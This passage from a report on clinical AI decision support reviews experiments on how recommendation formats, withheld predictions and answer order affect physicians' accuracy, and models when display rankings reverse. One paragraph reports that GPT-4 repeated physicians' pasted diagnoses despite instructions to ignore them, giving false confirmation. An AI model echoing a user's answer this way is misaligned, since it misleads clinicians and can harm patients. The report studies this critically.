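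The estimates are rough, though. Doctors tend to give vasopressors to patients who are deteriorating, so a treatment may look dangerous because sicker patients receive it. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing patients with similar degrees of organ failure, but no comparison of past records removes it entirely. Two of the complexity measures also depend on the model's estimates of which treatments were viable, so they partly identify cases where the model was unsure, which aren't necessarily the ones doctors get wrong.

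### How physicians used the model's advice

For the second part, Sivaraman and colleagues recruited 228 US critical care physicians, over 90% of whom had at least five years of intensive care experience. The researchers wrote six vignettes based on the records of real patients with complex sepsis. Each physician worked through four to six vignettes and chose one of 14 to 16 treatments for each patient's next four hours.

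One of the patients was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 71/53. She had already received a litre of fluid. More fluid might have raised her blood pressure, but she was slightly breathless and had faint crackles in her lungs, a possible sign that fluid was collecting there.

Five sepsis experts, who did not see the AI's advice, had rated every treatment for every patient from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). A decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient. Each patient had between one and four optimal treatments.

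The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three formats. "Recommended Treatment" showed the treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death. "Options to Consider" showed the two or three treatments with the lowest risk. "Options to Avoid" showed the one to three treatments with the highest risk. Each physician also handled one randomly chosen case without AI. The last column compares each format with these unaided decisions.

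| Format | Optimal decisions | Optimal if physicians had always followed the advice | Odds ratio against no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – | – |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% | 1.69 (1.10 to 2.58) |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | 1.08 (0.72 to 1.63) |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0.81 (0.54 to 1.22) |

No format differed significantly from working without AI. The interval for the single recommendation excludes 1 (no difference), but the P value is 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons. The single recommendation did significantly better than Options to Avoid (P = 0.002) but not than Options to Consider (P = 0.14).

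Even the significant result is weaker than it looks. Sivaraman and colleagues had planned to analyse the full seven-point ratings, but switched to the share of optimal decisions because it is easier to interpret. With the full ratings, the recommendation still did better than Options to Avoid, but the difference was barely significant (P = 0.049) and the odds ratio fell from 2.08 to 1.46.

Surprisingly, the single recommendation did no apparent harm. It was optimal in only about a third of cases, so its error rate was well above the break-even rates calculated earlier for using AI advice at all. Yet physicians who saw it did at least as well as those working alone, and much better than if they had copied it.

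### Moving part of the way towards bad advice

Sivaraman and colleagues attribute this to what they call advice adaptation. A physician who disagrees with a recommendation may reconsider the patient's case and make a decision close to the recommendation without fully accepting it.

To look for this, they placed the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. A treatment was adjacent to the AI's choice if it matched on one side and differed by one step on the other. For example, a physician might accept the AI's advice about fluids but add a vasopressor. The case of the woman with the kidney infection shows how this could help. Physicians who saw a recommendation for her were 24 points more likely than unaided physicians to choose a plan that made the vasopressor conditional on how she responded to fluid. The AI couldn't have recommended that plan, because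 none of its twelve combinations was conditional.

Across the six cases, the share of physicians choosing exactly what the AI recommended rose from 8.0% without AI to 26.8% with it. This increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations, so physicians did follow some bad advice. The share choosing an adjacent treatment depended on the quality of the advice:

- When the recommendation was good, it fell from 48.7% to 21.3%.
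- When the recommendation was poor, it rose from 25.5% to 38.8%.

The difference between these two changes is highly significant, and Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that physicians adapted advice selectively. But most of the difference comes from the fall with good recommendations, probably because physicians who had been one step away accepted the better treatment. The evidence for adaptation is the 13-point rise with poor recommendations, which was not significant (P = 0.09). The researchers also added this analysis after collecting the data.

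The benefit of moving closer to poor advice depends on how wrong the advice is. When the recommendation was poor in these cases, adjacent treatments were far more likely to be optimal than treatments further away (odds ratio 48.4), so the best treatment was often one step from the AI's choice. A physician could have reached it by compromising between the recommendation and their own view, without working out what was wrong with the recommendation. If the AI had been wrong by several steps, the same compromise would probably have led to a worse treatment. Six vignettes are too few to show how often a poor recommendation is this close to a good one.

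Adaptation also requires an answer that can be partly right. Clinicians can adjust a dose or a treatment plan, but a radiologist can't move halfway from "cancer" to "no cancer", except by ordering another test. The result may therefore apply better to treatment than to diagnosis.

The physicians' comments somewhat support the idea that disagreement made them think. Seven wrote that the AI had encouraged them to think harder about the patient or reassess the case, and five of those had seen the single recommendation. One said, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." Physicians given a single recommendation were also more likely to report that the AI had made them second-guess their plan. But these are impressions from a small share of the 228 physicians.

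### Why less direct advice didn't help

Physicians seemed to defer to poor advice in the two less direct formats, although the researchers had expected these formats to protect them by leaving them more to work out for themselves. When Options to Consider contained poor advice, the share of physicians choosing one of the listed treatments rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. When Options to Avoid warned against a good treatment, the share choosing that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

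Some physicians found the lists confusing. One complained, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Another 23 physicians, all in the group that saw Options to Avoid, said they would rather know what to do than what not to do. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that interpreting a list took physicians' attention away from the patient, whereas a single recommendation was simple enough to leave them time to think about the case.

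These formats differ in how directly they tell the physician what to do, but not in how much they explain. The single recommendation came with a general statement that it was based on deaths among 100 similar patients, but it didn't explain why this patient should have fluids or a vasopressor. In this report's terms, all three formats are closer to recommendation-only than to explanation-only or to a recommendation with an explanation. Options to Avoid leaves the choice of treatment to the physician, as an explanation-only display does, but gives no evidence to base that choice on.

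The results therefore don't count against Miller's evaluative AI, which does give such evidence. But they suggest that its first step, narrowing the options to a few plausible ones, isn't enough by itself. Options to Consider did roughly that, and physicians who saw it performed about as well as those without AI. It's unclear whether evidence about each option would have helped, although 23 physicians, spread almost evenly over the three formats, asked for an explanation of what caused the AI's advice.

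The experiment also included no simple cases. In the records, the model's advantage was smaller for more complex cases, but the vignettes can't show whether the formats would have ranked differently for patients whose treatment was clearer.

### A simulation of nurses' errors

*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* does vary AI accuracy and complexity together, but only in a mathematical model. It calculates how often a nurse makes a mistake by following wrong advice:

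$$\text{error} = R\,(1-A)$$

Here $A$ is the AI's accuracy and $R$ is reliance, the probability that the nurse follows the AI. For a nurse with no experience,

$$R = 0.471 + 0.201A + 0.20C + 0.10AC$$

where $C$ is the complexity of the task, from 0 (low) to 1 (high). The table shows the predicted error rates for these novices.

| AI accuracy | Low complexity | Moderate complexity | High complexity |
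|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Complexity adds 12 percentage points to the error rate when the AI is right half the time, but only 2 or 3 points when it is right 90% of the time. In the model, complexity makes nurses follow the AI more often, which adds few errors when the AI is rarely wrong.

According to the table, if an AI is 90% accurate on simple tasks and 50% accurate on complex ones, novices' error rate rises from 7% to 41% between the two. The drop in AI accuracy alone would add about 22 points, and the extra complexity alone about 3. The remaining 10 or so arise only because both happen at once, so that nurses rely on the AI most when it is least reliable.

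That result follows from the simulation's assumptions and isn't evidence of how nurses behave. The value of 0.20 for complexity is an assumption, not an estimate from data. The two figures that do come from data, 0.471 and 0.201, are based on laypeople who used an AI to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again. The main model also assumes that nurses are always right when they overrule the AI. It has no term for how the AI presents its output, so it can't compare the three modes.

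A recent experiment gives some reason to doubt two of its assumptions. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject AI recommendations in 21 vignettes each. The AI was right in 10 of the 21, and the clinicians learned after each vignette whether it had been right.

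The clinicians accepted 66% of the recommendations overall, including 83.5% of the correct ones and 50.0% of the incorrect ones. The simulation assumes that reliance is the same for both. If the clinicians had accepted both at the same 66% rate, they would have accepted wrong advice in about 35% of all decisions, rather than the actual 26%. They also rejected correct advice in another 8% of decisions, a mistake that the simulation's main model leaves out.

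The clinicians also trusted the AI less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, when they thought a case was hard to diagnose. The simulation, in contrast, assumes that complexity increases reliance. But less trust does not always mean less reliance, since the clinicians also reported less trust in wrong recommendations and still accepted half of them.

Neither finding would necessarily hold in practice. The AI was wrong more than half the time and clinicians got immediate feedback on every case, so they had unusually good reasons to be suspicious. That makes it more worrying that they accepted wrong advice 50% of the time. Choudhury and colleagues used a single display, so their experiment can't show whether explanations would have changed that rate.

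### How the ranking could reverse

The overall accuracy of each mode depends on how accurate clinicians are in four kinds of case (easy or hard, with the AI right or wrong) and on how common each kind is. Let $k$ be the share of hard cases, and let $e_E$ and $e_H$ be the AI's error rates on easy and hard cases. If $a$ stands for clinicians' accuracy when the AI is right and $b$ for their accuracy when it is wrong, then

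$$\text{accuracy} = (1-k)\big[(1-e_E)\,a_E + e_E\,b_E\big] + k\big[(1-e_H)\,a_H + e_H\,b_H\big]$$

The numbers in the following example are invented because no experiment has measured all of them. They are based on the assumptions that an explanation makes clinicians more likely to accept the AI's answer, as it did for the students in Wuhan, and that hiding the answer makes it less influential, whether it is right or wrong.

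| Invented accuracy | Recommendation-only | Recommendation with explanation | Explanation-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case, AI right | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Easy case, AI wrong | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Hard case, AI right | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Hard case, AI wrong | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

Suppose that 30% of cases are hard, and that the AI is wrong on 5% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones. With the recommendation alone, clinicians are right on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 94.25% of easy cases and 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 62% of hard ones. Weighting these by 70% and 30% gives 84.6% overall. The next table repeats the calculation for the other modes, for a harder mix of cases and for an AI that errs more on hard cases, with the error rate on easy cases kept at 5%.

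| Hard cases | AI error on hard cases | Recommendation-only | Recommendation with explanation | Explanation-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 84.6% | 86.0% | 83.5% |
| 70% | 40% | 71.7% | 72.7% | 71.2% |
| 30% | 60% | 81.9% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| 70% | 60% | 65.4% | 64.6% | 68.4% |

In the first row, the recommendation with explanation is best and explanation-only is worst. Raising the share of hard cases doesn't change that order. If the AI instead errs more on hard cases, the recommendation with explanation is only just ahead. With both changes, the order reverses, and explanation-only leads by 3 points. A hospital that tested the displays on routine patients could therefore choose the wrong one for a clinic that sees mostly difficult referrals.

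The hospital couldn't see this from the AI's overall error rate. In the first row, the AI is wrong in 15.5% of all cases. If those errors were spread evenly over easy and hard cases, the recommendation with explanation would score 88.6% instead of 86.0%, and explanation-only would score 84.6% instead of 83.5%. Concentrating the same number of errors on hard cases lowers the score for the explained recommendation more than twice as much as for explanation-only, because clinicians who see the explained recommendation are least able to recover from an AI error on a hard case.

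The reversal occurs only when the AI is poor. In the last row, the AI is wrong in 43.5% of all cases, and clinicians might do better without it, whichever mode it uses. But an AI that is poor on complex cases may still have good average results, as the sepsis model did.

The example also treats every answer as either right or wrong and assumes that the AI's error rate doesn't change how clinicians respond to each kind of case. Physicians who can adjust a recommendation, as some did in the sepsis vignettes, might do better than 35% on hard cases when the AI's recommendation is wrong, which would favour showing it.

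Explanation-only's lead in the last row depends most on the assumption that clinicians are right in half of the hard cases where the hidden recommendation is wrong. If they were right in only 42% of those cases, explanation-only would score 65.1%, just behind the bare recommendation. A misleading explanation could easily lower their accuracy that much.

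## Should the mode change from case to case?

In the invented example, showing the recommendation with an explanation gave the best results whenever the AI was right, and showing only the explanation did so whenever it was wrong. A system that always picked the better of these two displays would raise accuracy from 86.0% to 89.1% with the routine mix of cases, and from 68.4% to 74.0% with mostly hard cases and the weaker AI. Those gains are out of reach because the system would have to detect every AI error, and an AI that could do that could correct them. But a system can estimate how likely it is to be right about a particular patient and use that estimate to choose the display. It could withhold a doubtful recommendation, ask for the clinician's answer before showing its own, or report how often the AI has been right about similar patients.

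### Withholding doubtful recommendations

In selective prediction, a system shows a recommendation only if it is likely enough to be right. The simplest test is a confidence threshold. Suppose an AI assesses 100 patients and is wrong about 20 of them. With a threshold of 70%, it might withhold 30 recommendations, 12 of them wrong. Clinicians would see the other 70, of which 8 (11%) are wrong, but they would not see the 18 correct recommendations that the system withheld.

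The break-even formula gives a way to set the threshold. If $c$ is the chance that the AI is right about this patient, and $g$ and $h$ are again the gain from a correct recommendation and the loss from a wrong one, showing the recommendation helps on average if

$$c\,g > (1-c)\,h, \quad\text{or}\quad c > \frac{h}{g+h}$$

The threshold is one minus the break-even error rate, so it would be about 66% for the radiologists reading mammograms and 70% for the dermatologists.

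This works only if the AI's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that the AI is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Many models, especially deep-learning ones, are poorly calibrated, as *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) points out. If a model reports 90% confidence on cases where it is right only 60% of the time, its errors will pass the threshold.

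The formula also assumes that clinicians who see no recommendation decide as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Most were hospital physicians, and about a quarter were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The clinicians read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic lung disease. A patient could need any combination of the three, or none.

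Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI gave a score from 0 to 100 for each disease. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores. For the other 134, they replaced the harmful scores with the message "the model defers to you". A clinician in this second group might see a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia.

The researchers used the known diagnoses, rather than a confidence threshold, to choose which of the AI's predictions to withhold. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions, and about 90% of those 28 were wrong. With a real threshold, clinicians would see more of the wrong predictions and fewer of the correct ones, so the experiment tested withholding under very favourable conditions.

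| | No AI | All predictions shown | Harmful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The 28 mostly wrong predictions** | | | |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| **The 107 mostly right predictions** | | | |
| Correct treatment decisions | 76% | 81% | 83% |

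Wrong AI predictions significantly reduced treatment accuracy, from 62% to 50%. When the AI withheld them, accuracy was 55%, which was not significantly different from 62%. Jabbour and colleagues did not report a test of 55% against 50%, so it is also uncertain whether withholding wrong predictions improved accuracy.

The change in the kind of mistake is clearer. Withholding brought unnecessary treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians missed 42% of the treatments that patients needed, significantly more than the 31% they missed without AI. They missed just as many when they saw the wrong predictions, so compared with showing everything, withholding reduced unnecessary treatments but not missed ones.

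The results for diagnoses were more favourable. Accuracy was 62% with predictions withheld and 63% without AI, and the rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% was not statistically significant. The researchers had registered diagnostic accuracy in advance as their main outcome, so the warning about missed treatments deserves some caution.

### Why did clinicians miss more treatments?

A clinician may take a missing pneumonia score as a sign that the patient doesn't have pneumonia. The researchers tried to prevent this by making clinicians confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" when it withholds a score. But people can confirm this and still be influenced by the missing score. The remaining scores may also have drawn attention to the other diseases. A clinician who has just found heart failure has an explanation for the breathlessness and may stop looking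 for pneumonia.

Because the cases without AI always came first, another possibility is that clinicians had grown tired or less careful by the later ones. Missed treatments did not rise for the diseases that the AI predicted well, which counts against general tiredness, but correct predictions could have hidden such an effect. A group that treated all nine patients without AI would have shown whether this happened.

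Experience with AI might help clinicians when predictions are withheld. Among the 78 clinicians who had used decision support before, missed treatments were 2 points higher with predictions withheld than without AI, compared with 13 points among the other 181. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference, and the experienced group was also older and included a larger share of physicians. Training clinicians to treat a withheld prediction as no information would take little effort to try.

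These results also change the best confidence threshold for showing a prediction. If withholding a score had left clinicians as accurate as they were without AI, showing a wrong prediction would have lowered accuracy by 12 points (from 62% to 50%) and showing a correct one would have raised it by 5 (from 76% to 81%). The threshold would then be 12/17, or 71%. But withholding a wrong prediction raised accuracy by only 5 points, which lowers the threshold to about 50%. A well-calibrated model's confidence in its own yes-or-no answer is never below 50%, so no prediction would be worth withholding. The same calculation for diagnoses gives 60%. These thresholds are rough because the differences are small and their intervals wide, but they show that the best threshold depends heavily on how clinicians respond to a withheld score.

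Showing a doubtful recommendation with a warning may be better than hiding it. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to leave uncertain cases to people, who still saw its prediction. This may not carry over to medicine, where few hospitals would let an AI decide alone, but it is a reason to test showing a low-confidence recommendation against showing none. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a breast cancer study, participants trusted the AI less when it showed a low confidence score than when it showed no score. Lower trust doesn't necessarily mean that they were better at rejecting its errors.

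### Asking for the clinician's answer first

A system can show every recommendation but ask clinicians for their own answer first. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing software to make people think before they accept an answer. Other forms make people wait for the AI's answer or request it. In an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), laypeople relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to answer first. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, cite that result and warn that cognitive forcing can also take extra time and make people less willing to work with an AI.

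Their own experiment tested the order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own.

The eight revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and switched in about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. The table shows their accuracy on the findings that radiologists usually agree on, where the correct answer is most certain.

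| | AI shown from the start | Radiologist answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Showing the AI from the start raised accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 when the AI was wrong, so the two effects would cancel out if the AI were wrong on about 33% (2/6) of findings. It was wrong on only about 6%, which favours showing it from the start. But with so few radiologists, neither difference is reliable, and the two groups' accuracy over all findings was almost the same (91% and 90%).

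Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI took no longer than those who saw it from the start. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. Those who saw the AI from the start were more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they found something the AI had not flagged (11% of such findings, against 6%). A disagreement with the AI may therefore be more useful if it comes before the clinician has settled on an answer.

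Whether radiologists saw the AI's output before or after giving their own answer mattered less for urgent findings. When the AI flagged a finding that needed urgent care, radiologists reported it 67% of the time if they had seen the AI from the start and 65% if they had answered first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into the urgent ones. The comparison wasn't part of their original plan, but if it holds up, answering first would protect clinicians least on the findings where mistakes are most dangerous, because they already examine those carefully.

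### A newer comparison with physicians

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders in 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each, they listed possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps.

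In the AI-first group, 27 physicians gave the case to a customised version of GPT-4 and could read its analysis before writing their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered alone, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise their answers. In both groups, the AI could also produce a table that compared its diagnoses with the physician's and criticised each one, so both displays gave a recommendation with explanation.

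| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (first answers of the AI-second group) | 75% | – |
| AI second | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

Both the AI-first group and the group that answered first scored significantly higher than physicians without AI. The AI-first group scored 3 points higher than the answer-first group, but this difference was not significant (from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 higher), nor was the difference in time. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This is the best evidence that clinicians do worse when they answer before using the AI, though it is one of several comparisons in a self-described exploratory study.

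The scores combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so we can't tell from them whether answering first kept physicians from accepting its errors. GPT-4 alone scored higher than the average physician in either group, which favours any order that gives it more influence. The result could be different with a worse AI.

In this experiment, unlike in the veterinary study, the AI could copy the clinician's answers. The AI-second physicians pasted in their answers with the case, and GPT-4 tended to repeat them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the AI-second cases but only 3% of the AI-first ones. A physician with a wrong diagnosis could then get false confirmation from an AI that had copied it. A system that asks for the clinician's answer first should therefore keep it from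 the AI until the AI has produced its own.

### What clinicians lose by answering first

In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) combined six experiments in which more than 300 medical professionals read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and images of the gut, and gave their own answers before seeing the AI's advice. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. The pooled figures imply that they accepted the AI's answer about a third of the time when only the AI was right, and about a sixth of the time when only they were right. Even so, their accuracy rose by 3.5 points on average.

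None of the six experiments had a group that saw the AI from the start, so they can't show how much of this resistance came from answering first. The trauma clinicians, who had often answered before the recommendation appeared, behaved similarly. But the ear specialists and residents, who had recorded a diagnosis three months earlier, accepted most correct advice. Clinicians may find it harder to give up an answer they committed to moments before seeing the AI's than one they have forgotten. Differences in the tasks could also explain the contrast.

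People are less likely to give up a first answer when they are sure of it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in a first answer lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. This helps if confident people are usually right, but clinicians who are confident and wrong will be the hardest to correct.

Xu and colleagues also found no clear effect of order on accuracy in skin disease. The main reason to ask for a first answer is therefore to keep clinicians from accepting errors. A system could ask for one only when a wrong recommendation would be especially harmful or the AI's confidence is low. Fogliato and colleagues similarly suggest making the order depend on the AI's confidence. But clinicians would soon learn that a request for a first answer means the AI is unsure, and that could influence their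 answer just as a blank space does.

### Telling clinicians how the AI did on similar cases

A confidence figure is the model's own estimate. A hospital could instead calculate how often the AI was right for similar past patients and show the result beside the recommendation. The radiologist reading the smoker's chest X-ray might learn that the AI was right for 80% of patients overall but only 60% of those with a possible lesion behind a bone. This is still recommendation-only, because the radiologist learns how far to trust the answer but is given no reason for it.

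*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of information for physicians. The evidence comes from an experiment with 272 participants, which *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. The participants were US adults from an online panel, not physicians. They guessed whether people in California earned more or less than $80,000 a year, based on facts such as their age, education and working hours.

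Behzad and colleagues trained a model to predict income, then trained a decision tree to sort people into groups by how often the model was right about them. For each person, the display could show the AI's accuracy for that person's group as well as its overall accuracy of 80%. After ten practice rounds, participants judged 40 people and learned after each one whether they had been right.

| Display | Correct answers |
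|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction alone | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The last two displays were significantly better than no AI. Stating the overall accuracy made little difference, presumably because it doesn't help users decide which of the AI's answers to doubt. Showing accuracy for similar people did 2.5 points better than showing the prediction alone, but chance could easily produce that difference in groups of this size. An ordinary confidence figure did at least as well as accuracy for similar people.

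In the original results, information about similar cases made the AI's confident errors more persuasive. The results don't support Wang's claim that this information was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people, and the researchers had chosen these eight so that the figure on the screen was suitably low for four and misleadingly high for four. When it was low, participants who saw the AI's accuracy for similar people had about 0.55 times the odds of following the wrong prediction, compared with those who saw the prediction alone. When it was misleadingly high, their odds were 1.9 times as high. A misleadingly high confidence figure raised the odds to 2.8 times, but the two displays did not differ significantly.

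Warnings about an AI's known weaknesses have also had mixed results. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people were worse at distinguishing two types of woodpecker when they saw only the AI's wrong predictions than when they had no AI. A description of the AI's failure prevented this drop in performance. But where descriptions improved overall accuracy, most of the gain came from people relying more on the AI in cases the descriptions did not cover.

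The method also needs many past cases. If the AI was right about 32 of 40 similar patients, its measured accuracy is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 68% to 92%. With 400 similar patients, the margin shrinks to about 4 points either way. A hospital can get larger groups by using a looser definition of "similar", but then the figure is less specific to the current patient. Patients with unusual combinations of disease have the fewest matches, and the AI may well be least reliable for them.

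### How a hospital could choose a mode

A hospital can't rely on official rules to make this choice. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* notes that a leading US risk framework and the EU AI Act both call for human oversight but do not examine how AI changes people's decisions. A hospital would have to measure those changes with its own clinicians and patients, which it could do in five steps.

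1. Collect past cases with reliable diagnoses, and have some of the hospital's clinicians judge them without AI to find out which are hard. Use separate unaided results for the comparison with the AI, to avoid the problem that the diagnostic copilot experiment had.

2. Test each display on easy and hard cases, with the AI right and wrong. Include a group without AI, and assign displays at random. A random sample of patients will contain too few of some combinations. In the invented example, with 30% hard cases, the AI was wrong on an easy case in only 3.5% of all cases. The hospital would need nearly 2,900 decisions with each display to get 100 of these, and even 100 would leave a margin of error of about 10 points. It is more practical to include extra cases of the rare kinds and then weight the results to match the hospital's usual mix. The proportion of errors shouldn't be too unnatural,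 though, since the general practitioners diagnosing lung lesions noticed a less reliable AI within five patients.

3. Count missed and unnecessary treatments separately, and decide how much each matters before seeing the results. For acute respiratory failure, Jabbour and colleagues think that a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one. A display that reduces only unnecessary treatments would then be worth less than its accuracy suggests. The hospital should also record how long decisions take, because a display that adds a minute per patient may be affordable in a clinic but not in an emergency department.

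4. If one display is best for every kind of case, use it throughout. If not, look for a rule based on something the system knows before the clinician decides, such as the AI's confidence or the type of patient. Then test the rule itself with clinicians. Simply combining the best results from step 2 would assume that clinicians react to a changing display as they do to a fixed one, and the experiment on withheld predictions shows that they may not.

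5. Repeat the test when the model changes, when the hospital starts to see different patients or when clinicians have had time to get used to the system. Between tests, staff can follow up a random sample of patients and check whether the AI's error rate on hard cases has moved.

The measure of reliance also needs careful interpretation. Cabitza and colleagues propose a single score for "appropriate reliance" and treat anything below 30% as poor. Across their six experiments, it averaged 28%. But when the clinician and the AI are both right, the case counts towards the score only if the clinician becomes more confident. A clinician who was already certain and correct therefore lowers the score, so a low score does not necessarily mean poor judgement. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are easier to interpret because they cover only cases where either the clinician or the AI was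 wrong.

Measuring either of these proportions requires clinicians to answer before they see the AI, and answering first can change how they use it. A hospital that plans to show the AI from the start should therefore compare displays mainly by the accuracy of final decisions, and measure reliance in a separate group.
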